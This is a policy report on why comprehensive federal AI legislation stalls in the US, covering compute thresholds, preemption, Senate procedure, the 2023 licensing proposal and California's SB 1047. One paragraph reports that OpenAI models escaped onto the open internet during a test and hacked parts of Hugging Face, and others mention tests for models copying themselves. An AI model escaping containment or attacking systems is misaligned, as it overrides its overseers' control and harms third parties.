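# Why Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation Is Hard to Pass in the United States: Fairness to the Industry, Competition with China and Public Confidence

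## The three aims and how a bill becomes law

As of 4 December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). It governs the technology through a mixture of older general-purpose statutes, state AI laws, executive orders and company promises, including a voluntary accord that six technology companies reached with the White House in September. Several rival bills are pending in Congress, but even people who want a federal statute doubt that one will pass soon. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that at a Washington panel on 1 December, a Republican state legislator from Utah and the head of a privacy group both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. The head of a technology trade association expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive the result would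 be.

"Comprehensive" here means a statute that places binding duties on AI developers nationwide. It need not cover every use of AI, but a law against a single misuse does not qualify. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, punishes people who share intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but does not regulate how developers build models. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal statute that gave an agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, and Congress has passed none since.

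Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. US bills usually define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as a company or other body that has trained such a model or begun to. The rival bills differ widely in what they would require of these developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described several of them. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards institute write guidelines for monitoring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports. The strictest, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development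 until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A legislator can therefore sincerely favor federal AI rules and still vote against most of these bills.

### The three aims

Legislators want a law that is fair to the industry, which in this debate chiefly means one that does not favor the largest companies. The strongest reason to worry that a law would favor them is that much of the cost of an audit, a safety plan or a legal team is fixed. If that cost is $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends 25 percent. An incumbent, meaning an established company large enough to bear costs that a new competitor may not be able to bear, could therefore rationally welcome such a rule.

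The underlying fear is regulatory capture, in which a rule or a regulator comes to serve the regulated firms, usually the largest, instead of the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13 percent in the 115th Congress (2017–2019) to 37 percent in the 119th, which began in 2025. Academia's share fell from 26 to 15 percent. These figures are evidence of industry's access to lawmakers, which does not by itself establish capture. Private companies now build most frontier models, so a committee that wants to understand them has good reason to call the people who make them.

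They also want to avoid losing ground to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents of broad regulation fear that constraints could cause the United States to lose its lead in advanced AI and harm its economy and security. The strongest version of this argument is that an American statute does not bind developers in China. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most capable systems may be built where Congress cannot regulate their safety. The United States would then have given up an advantage without removing the danger.

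This argument holds only if the rule in question slows developers down and Chinese developers face nothing similar. Whether the first condition is met depends on the rule. The second is doubtful, since China has enacted targeted AI laws and was working on broader ones when the Research Service wrote.

Legislators also want to keep the public both safe and confident. The case for safety rests mainly on catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one incident (each bill sets its own figures). A lawsuit afterwards cannot undo harm on that scale, and the people harmed never agreed to the risk. The worry became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes lawmakers "scurrying"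 to respond.

Public confidence is different from safety, although speeches often treat them as the same. Supporters of broad rules argue that public trust would help the industry by encouraging people to use its products. But a law can raise trust without making products safer, for example by requiring disclosures that nobody checks. Strict tests can also improve safety without reassuring the public if the results stay secret.

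### Where the aims collide

Fairness and safety conflict over whom to exempt. The usual tool is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A single chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 such chips would need about a month. The threshold is attractive because hardly any small firm can reach it.

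The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its danger, which depends on what the model can do. A small company might develop a dangerous ability in one field, such as biology, with far less computation or by further training a model that somebody else built. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but would also make more small firms pay for audits. Revenue is a worse guide to danger than computation, though exempting companies by revenue looks fairer. A well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it has sold anything.

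Making the rules light for everybody doesn't solve the problem either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the privacy group on the December panel, dismissed the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." Critics will say much the same about any mild bill. A demanding bill would address that criticism but raise the fixed costs that protect incumbents.

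The conflict between safety and competition with China is sharpest over review before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed that developers give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before they deploy it. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, a hostile account from a libertarian magazine, adds that the department could nationalize the technology if it thought certain "adverse scenarios" likely enough. A Chinese rival can catch up while a developer waits for an official. The length of that wait is an empirical question missing from the slogans on both sides. A 30-day review that runs alongside the company's own testing might cause almost no delay, while an open-ended one could set the company back a product cycle.

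The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce secretary a different kind of power, to suspend work on a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." An emergency power like this causes no delay in ordinary cases, but it works only if the secretary learns of the danger early enough.

Public distrust can also slow the industry, so competition with China is not only an argument for fewer rules. According to Crowell & Moring, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures in November 2026 to restrict data centers, which house the chips that AI runs on. Much of that anger is about electricity and water, and a safety law might do little to calm it. Still, a developer who cannot build a data center loses more time than an audit would take.

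Fairness to the industry and competition with China conflict over open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or change them. Small American firms benefit greatly because they can build on models they could not afford to train. Chinese developers can download the same files. A law restricting publication would keep American models from Chinese developers, but it would also leave American start-ups to rent access from the incumbents or use Chinese open-weight models.

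Safety requirements also complicate this choice. A developer can easily shut down a model on its own servers but cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. A law requiring developers to keep a working off switch could therefore effectively ban open-weight release unless it deals with those copies expressly.

### Federal law over state law

Every broad federal bill also has to settle what happens to state laws. A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter in two main ways. Suppose Congress required developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while one state required a report within 24 hours and another allowed two weeks. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal law does, so the 24-hour rule would no longer apply and the limit would be 72 hours everywhere. Floor preemption displaces only weaker state laws, so the 24-hour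 rule would remain in force and the 72-hour limit would replace the two-week one.

Real laws are harder to rank than deadlines. If a state requires a fuller report than federal law does but allows more time for it, someone has to decide which law is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who would decide as an open question about the FRONTIER Act, which its Democratic author is rewriting to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

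Bills that preempt state law usually also include savings clauses, which name the kinds of state law that the federal act leaves in place. The FRONTIER Act's clauses protect laws of general application, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing. How much these clauses protect depends heavily on their wording. If courts read "developer" broadly, they might treat a state rule written for users of AI as a rule for developers, which the clause would not protect.

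The industry objects to what it calls a patchwork of differing state AI laws that one company must follow at once. Matt Schruers, the trade association head on the December panel, argued that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most and that some might withdraw from a state altogether. Fairness to small firms is therefore a reason for one national rule, which a ceiling delivers more reliably than a floor. Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections in the federal law, leaving states little reason to go further, and that courts could settle direct conflicts as usual. His answer is coherent, but it would require Congress to pass a stricter law than any it has yet brought to a vote.

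### The ordinary route of a bill

A bill begins when a member introduces it in the House of Representatives or the Senate. In the House, the Speaker refers it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. According to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*, more than two dozen congressional committees have a claim to jurisdiction over AI. A committee can hold hearings, amend the text at a session known as a markup and send the bill on, but most bills die because a committee takes no action on them.

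Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, faced this problem in June 2026 with a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because the draft covered research funding, classroom curriculum and workforce programs as well as safety. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills. The bills sent to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

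Splitting a bill shortens the wait at each committee, but it also breaks up the bargain, since a member who wants the research grants no longer has to accept the safety rules to get them. Obernolte has talked of rejoining the pieces for a floor vote. A single AI committee would avoid this problem, but incoming committee leaders are reportedly lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

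A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House, but the majority's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. That same week 107 Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and hold a vote on safeguards.

The Senate is harder because it has no general limit on debate, so a minority can block a bill by refusing to let debate end. Ending debate requires cloture, a vote that needs 60 of the 100 senators. Senators can skip this step by unanimous consent, as they did in January 2026 for the DEFIANCE Act, a bill against sexual deepfakes, but a single objection is enough to prevent that. The need for votes from both parties can delay a bill well before it reaches the floor. In July, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz, postponed a markup of AI bills because senators could not agree on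 a bipartisan package.

Some AI-related measures do win large majorities. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that covers energy permits and the effect of data centers on electricity bills. It places no safety duties on AI model developers.

Both chambers must pass the same text, which then goes to the president to sign or veto. If he does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law, unless Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning it, in which case it dies. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Democrats, with 56 Senate seats from January, will need four Republicans for cloture and, if every senator votes, 11 for an override.

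President Trump might veto a strict bill. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), his administration has asked Congress to preempt state laws that depart from its own approach. But a bill with floor preemption would leave the strictest of those laws in force.

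All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

### Two shortcuts, and the record so far

Budget reconciliation avoids cloture. Congress adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit, and the Senate can pass the resulting bill by a simple majority because debate on it is limited. But under the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, any senator can object to a provision that has no budgetary effect, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A duty to publish a safety plan would almost certainly fail this test, while a tax or a condition on a federal grant has a better chance. In 2025 Republicans tried to use reconciliation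 to pass a moratorium, or temporary ban, on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The other shortcut is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, which Congress enacts almost every year. Members' usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, became law as part of an NDAA. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the NDAA for 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Members are now trying to add limits on chip sales to China to the next NDAA.

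Congress passes much of its AI legislation this way. The Congressional Research Service found that members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence since the 115th Congress and that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in defense or appropriations acts. They funded research, set up offices or told agencies how to use AI themselves, and none placed general duties on private developers. Using a defense or appropriations act to impose such duties would be new.

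Other counts differ because they use different definitions of an AI bill. Stanford HAI counted 25 federal laws between 2016 and 2025, treating a large act with several AI provisions as one law. The Brennan Center for Justice counted more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress (2023–2025), none of which became law, according to tracker text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*.

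There is no comparable total of bills introduced in the 119th Congress. Buchanan reported in mid-2026 that Congress had passed only one AI bill, on deepfakes and "revenge porn." That count leaves out the provisions in the defense act. State legislatures, by contrast, enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

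## The 2023 proposal to license AI developers

The first serious attempt at a comprehensive federal AI law began on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the developers of the most powerful AI models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who then chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them," according to the hearing record in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023).

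Senators from both parties liked the idea of licensing AI developers. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license. He wanted an agency that could put a careless AI company out of business by revoking its license. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with the technology and needed an agency to do it. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, turned the idea into a written framework four months later.

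### What a license would have required

A company can sell most software without permission, and it answers to a court or a regulator if the software does harm. Under a licensing system, the company needs permission first.

When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that would license developers working on models above some level of capability and could revoke the license of any developer that broke the standards. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for particular dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results against published limits.

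Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. He wanted developers to argue that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, in a "safety case" that outside scientists would review. He also wanted the agency to monitor products after release and have the power to recall them.

It was less clear who would need a license. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman for a definition. Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest, though Congress would have to move it as training became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. But a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until after training and testing it. A capability threshold can therefore work for a license to release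 a model, but a license to train one must be based on a quantity that the developer can calculate beforehand.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI through existing regulators, and she warned that waiting for a new body could delay action on existing harms. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that rules about uses could govern a general tool that can produce both jokes and election fraud. She also couldn't picture a licensing scheme large enough to govern it. In reply, Altman narrowed his proposal considerably. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a license, but he wanted one for the systems that would come as developers approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

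Competition with China came up repeatedly. When asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman first named the risk that it would slow American industry while China or another country moved ahead. Durbin had already pointed out that an American agency would have no power over developers abroad. Altman replied that the United States had leverage through the supply of AI chips, and he proposed an agency that could be either American or global, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. His argument about leverage assumes that countries that need the chips would accept American standards to get them, but China might respond by making its own chips.

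Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that even if Congress created ten agencies, the companies' scientists would "run circles around" all of them unless the agencies had scientists of their own.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal called it the first tough and comprehensive legislative blueprint for AI and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023).

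The text published by Senator Blumenthal's office would require any company developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. To obtain a license, the company would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and incidents. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators included expressly to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between regulator and industry.

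The framework was much broader than Altman's proposal because it also covered models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, and had no exemption for small companies. A ten-person company selling facial recognition software to shops would have needed a license, just like OpenAI. The framework would also have let injured people sue AI companies and used export controls, which are federal limits on selling goods abroad, to keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia.

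The proposal left out much of what determines how a license works in practice, including a deadline for the oversight body's decisions, a fee and a standard for passing a test. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would have to settle definitions before it could sensibly license anyone. Such gaps are normal in an outline, but the missing details would largely determine whom the license hurt.

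Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, welcomed the framework, and its president, Brad Smith, called it "a strong and positive step." The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) quoted his remark in endorsing the framework. Supporters saw Microsoft's reaction as evidence that the industry could accept licensing, while critics thought it showed that companies like Microsoft would benefit from it.

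### How a license could protect incumbents

Start-ups, open-source developers and investors objected that a license would protect the leading companies from competition. Their argument starts with the fixed costs of compliance. If complying with a license cost $5 million a year, as in the earlier example, it would take 5 percent of revenue at a firm with $100 million in sales and 0.05 percent at a firm with $10 billion. If both firms kept a tenth of their revenue as profit, the license would take 50 percent of the smaller firm's profit and 0.5 percent of the larger firm's.

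The $5 million is only an illustration. Neither the framework nor the Senate roadmap that followed it included an estimate of what safety rules would cost a developer, so the two sides argued about fixed costs without knowing how large they were. Part of the cost would also vary, because a company that releases ten models a year has more to test than a company that releases one.

Waiting for a license may cost applicants more than the paperwork does, because an agency would have a limited number of qualified examiners. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would spend $30 million during a three-month wait, six times the yearly compliance cost in the example. An incumbent could keep selling its already licensed models while it waited. Officials also have reason to be slow, since the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but will rarely notice a product that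 never appeared.

The content of the standards could also help incumbents. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, with outside experts attacking the model to find its weaknesses. A new agency looking for a standard would naturally study that process, because few other companies had one. If the agency made the process compulsory, OpenAI would already comply. A newcomer with a different but equally safe method would have to copy OpenAI's or persuade the agency to accept its own.

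*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely in fields where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies. In a small example at the hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said that he loved his current job, then offered to send the senators recommendations of people who could do it.

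None of this requires corruption or bad faith by a company. The witnesses were also aware of the risk. Marcus warned that a showy but empty scheme could "keep out the little players," and Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. One of the perils he named was a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't." The critics doubted that Congress and an agency would keep to that aim once lobbyists and lawyers had worked on the details.

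Licensing was also hard to apply to open-source developers, because it presupposes a company that controls its product. Marcus said he was frightened by AutoGPT, open-source software that outsiders built within weeks of an OpenAI product release and that lets an AI system use the internet and source code. He thought an outside agency should check such a product for cybersecurity risks. If only the developer of the underlying model needed a license, the agency would never examine the software that worried Marcus. Requiring a license from everyone who builds on a model would cover that software, but it would also cover students and volunteers who have no revenue and can't afford even a small fixed cost.

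Investors in start-ups had reason to dislike licensing because they put in money years before a company earns any, and a regulator could refuse the license after the company had paid for its chips and researchers. Good engineering makes a refusal less likely but cannot rule it out if the standard is vague or the examiner is cautious.

There is less evidence that the incumbents wanted a license for these reasons. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because of capture, yet concedes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors and have more often taken advantage of existing ones. It adds that many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and media companies, would pressure an AI regulator. If those groups captured the agency, it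 would hold back the leading AI companies along with everyone else.

The large companies disagreed with each other. OpenAI asked for licensing, while IBM, a far older company, argued against a new agency. Motive is a poor test of a rule in any case, because a company can sincerely propose a rule that happens to protect incumbents, or support a good law out of self-interest.

### What happened under Europe's privacy law

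The best evidence on whether safety or consumer rules help large technology companies comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies process personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a firm's global revenue. Although the GDPR requires no license, it placed costly new duties on companies in markets with a few very large firms and many small ones, and researchers could compare those markets before and after it took effect.

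Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that websites hire to place advertisements, measure audiences and host content. When somebody opens a web page, the browser contacts these vendors' own domains, so researchers can see which vendors each site uses. Throughout 2018, they visited more than 27,000 sites, drawn from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide, while appearing to be a user in France.

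One week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Concentration in the vendor market, a measure of how much a few firms dominate it, had risen 17 percent from its earlier level. Websites tended to keep their biggest vendors and drop smaller ones, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase in concentration. In advertising, vendor use fell by 24 percent and concentration rose by 25.3 percent.

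The effect on the whole market was gone by the end of 2018. Only advertising remained different, with vendor use 6 percent below its old level and concentration 6.3 percent above it. Defenders of regulation can read this as a temporary shock, but websites may also have stopped worrying because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which could hide a lasting effect, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison. They therefore put most weight on the short-run results. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another cause that would fit that timing so closely. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the later journal article, keeps the same two headline figures.

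*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Losing an app matters little if hardly anybody used it, but the fall in entry is more troubling because nobody knows beforehand which new apps will turn out to be valuable.

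Of these arguments, the one about fixed costs probably carries over least to a handful of frontier developers. One person can write an app at home, so legal fees may exceed all the project's other costs. A frontier developer has to buy or rent enormous numbers of chips before it has a product. If a training run costs $500 million, a $5 million license adds 1 percent to the cost of entry, which is unlikely to deter an investor willing to provide the $500 million. The vendor market was also open enough for a rule to concentrate it. By contrast, Altman was describing a market without any license when he told the senators that only a relatively small number of companies would be able to build models at the frontier.

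The privacy evidence applies better to the framework's other target, high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Small firms can compete in those areas by adapting someone else's model, so a fixed cost could drive out or deter many of them.

Johnson and colleagues also suggest that concentration could increase for a reason unrelated to vendors' own costs. A website could prefer a large vendor because it expected that vendor to comply better and so expose the site to less legal risk. Hospitals and banks might choose AI suppliers in the same way. A license could weaken this preference, since a start-up and an incumbent would hold the same official approval, whereas websites under the GDPR had to guess which vendors complied. The privacy studies cannot show the effect of a queue for approvals, because the GDPR has no such queue.

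A law can strengthen large firms even if they had no hand in writing it, so market concentration is different from capture. The evidence on capture is thinner, and it points to a risk that the license's critics rarely emphasized. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak regulation or none, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer the discussion toward some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the companies' management of information.

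Seventeen interviews cannot establish how often capture happens or how much it changes a law. They show what informed observers fear, and the answers depend on whom the researchers chose to interview. Still, they are useful because they suggest that a captured Congress might pass no law at all, rather than a heavy licensing law.

### Exempting small firms, and the cost of having no rules

The obvious reply to the fixed-cost objection is to exempt small firms. Altman proposed this when he asked senators not to burden start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, and several states later wrote size thresholds into their laws. In spring 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a similar framework. Its safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks would have applied to "only the very largest and most advanced models," according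 to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office.

An exemption addresses the complaint of a company that will always stay below the threshold, but it does less for a start-up that hopes to cross it. Such a start-up is the most likely to challenge an incumbent, and it would face the full cost of the license just as it became a serious competitor. A lower fee for firms with little revenue, or a fixed deadline for the agency's decision, would help it more than an exemption. Altman also acknowledged that people can cause great harm with smaller models, so every exemption gives up some safety.

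Access to the regulator calls for different remedies, such as the Blumenthal–Hawley conflict-of-interest rules. Wei and colleagues recommend that government and civil society develop their own technical expertise and that the field find independent funding, which would make officials less reliant on the companies for information. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on the history of tobacco, drug and oil companies and recommends binding rules for dealings between government and industry. Such rules require public money and cause some inconvenience, but they do not require Congress to relax any safety standard. Licensed private auditors, which the FRONTIER Act would use, could shorten the queue, but someone would have to ensure that the auditors stayed independent.

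The other general reply is that having no rules favors incumbents too. The largest AI companies already have the chips, the customers and the money to survive a lawsuit. Without a public standard, a cautious buyer has little besides a developer's reputation to judge by. Montgomery told Durbin that IBM wanted regulation because "trust is our license to operate," but an established company can get much of that trust from its reputation, while a start-up can't. If an official test were affordable and quick, passing it might be the cheapest way for an unknown developer to show that its model was safe.

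This reply is sound, but only for a well-run license. A slow and expensive one could leave the start-up worse off than no license at all, and the 2023 proposals were not detailed enough to show which kind they would produce.

### The closed forums and the Senate roadmap

While Blumenthal and Hawley promoted their framework, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, ran a separate effort with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. In the autumn of 2023 the group held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators with more than 150 outside experts.

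The guest lists added to the suspicion of privileged access. Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia all attended the opening forum on 13 September, but union and civil rights leaders and the head of Hugging Face were there too. Marc Andreessen, a prominent venture capitalist, came to the October forum on innovation, as did the director of EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models. The organizers wanted experts to challenge each other candidly. They later published links to the participants' written statements, but the public could not hear how the chief executives answered questions.

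The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released its conclusions in May 2024 as a 31-page roadmap, which proposed neither a license nor a new regulator. Its clearest commitment was to federal spending on non-defense AI innovation, which the senators wanted to reach at least $32 billion a year. On safety, they encouraged companies to test their models and not to release systems that failed industry standards. They also asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when the law should require an evaluation before deployment, roughly the question senators had put to Altman a year earlier.

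The group did keep some ideas from the 2023 debate. Like Altman, it favored rules based on what a model can do, with substitute measures where tests were inadequate. It asked committees to study the differences between open and closed release, and it supported a federal review of laws that affect whether AI companies "of all sizes" can compete. For competition with China, it relied on research funding and stronger export controls, neither of which would slow American developers.

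Most reactions to the Senate roadmap were critical, as Miller and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, though IBM's chief executive praised it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the roadmap. The reason for this caution is uncertain because the senators did not explain why they had left out a license. Their forums had produced several competing ideas about which systems to regulate, and a document that needed the support of four senators from two parties was likely to favor spending over new duties.

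The group had begun its work because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. It still left most of the drafting to the committees, as National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported. By then the 118th Congress had less than eight months left, with a presidential election before it ended. ML Strategies, a lobbying and consulting firm, thought that Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive legislation in that time. It ended on 3 January 2025 without passing a comprehensive AI law or voting on the licensing framework.

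Altman's position had changed by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier call for a licensing agency with his new request for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down." He had raised the same concern about speed in his earlier testimony, but as a danger to avoid when designing an agency. Without OpenAI's support, the licensing proposal lost its most useful advocate, although its sponsors became harder to accuse of serving the company's interests.

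In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to submit frontier models for federal evaluation before deployment. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover a small facial recognition company that would have needed a license under the senators' 2023 framework. The penalty for deploying without clearance is $1 million a day, whatever the developer's size. Over a year, that is $365 million, or 3.65 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and more than three times the annual revenue of one that takes in $100 million.

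## The state laws on frontier AI and the question of who is covered

California's legislature used the 10^26-operation threshold a year before Blumenthal and Hawley put it in their bill. The threshold came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, and federal drafters now start from the distinction those laws make between large and small developers.

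### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of rented computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on additional data, also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

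Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm," such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

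If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one.

Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, including start-ups, investors and developers of open-weight models. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, replied that the $100 million and $10 million tests would exempt most smaller start-ups, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. He was right about the direct burden, because a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027 but not the dollar amounts, which moved only with inflation.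 A start-up that spent $5 million on training would have stayed exempt whatever the agency did.

Open-weight developers had a more serious complaint. The bill required a developer to test for the dangers of later changes to its model, including the removal of its safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can try to remove its safeguards, so a developer that published the parameters would have had to consider how the model might behave without any. A cautious company might have decided not to publish them, which would have hurt start-ups that the bill did not cover.

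The legislature had partly addressed this complaint. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it did not amount to a ban on open-weight release. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, had to approve any new compute threshold.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

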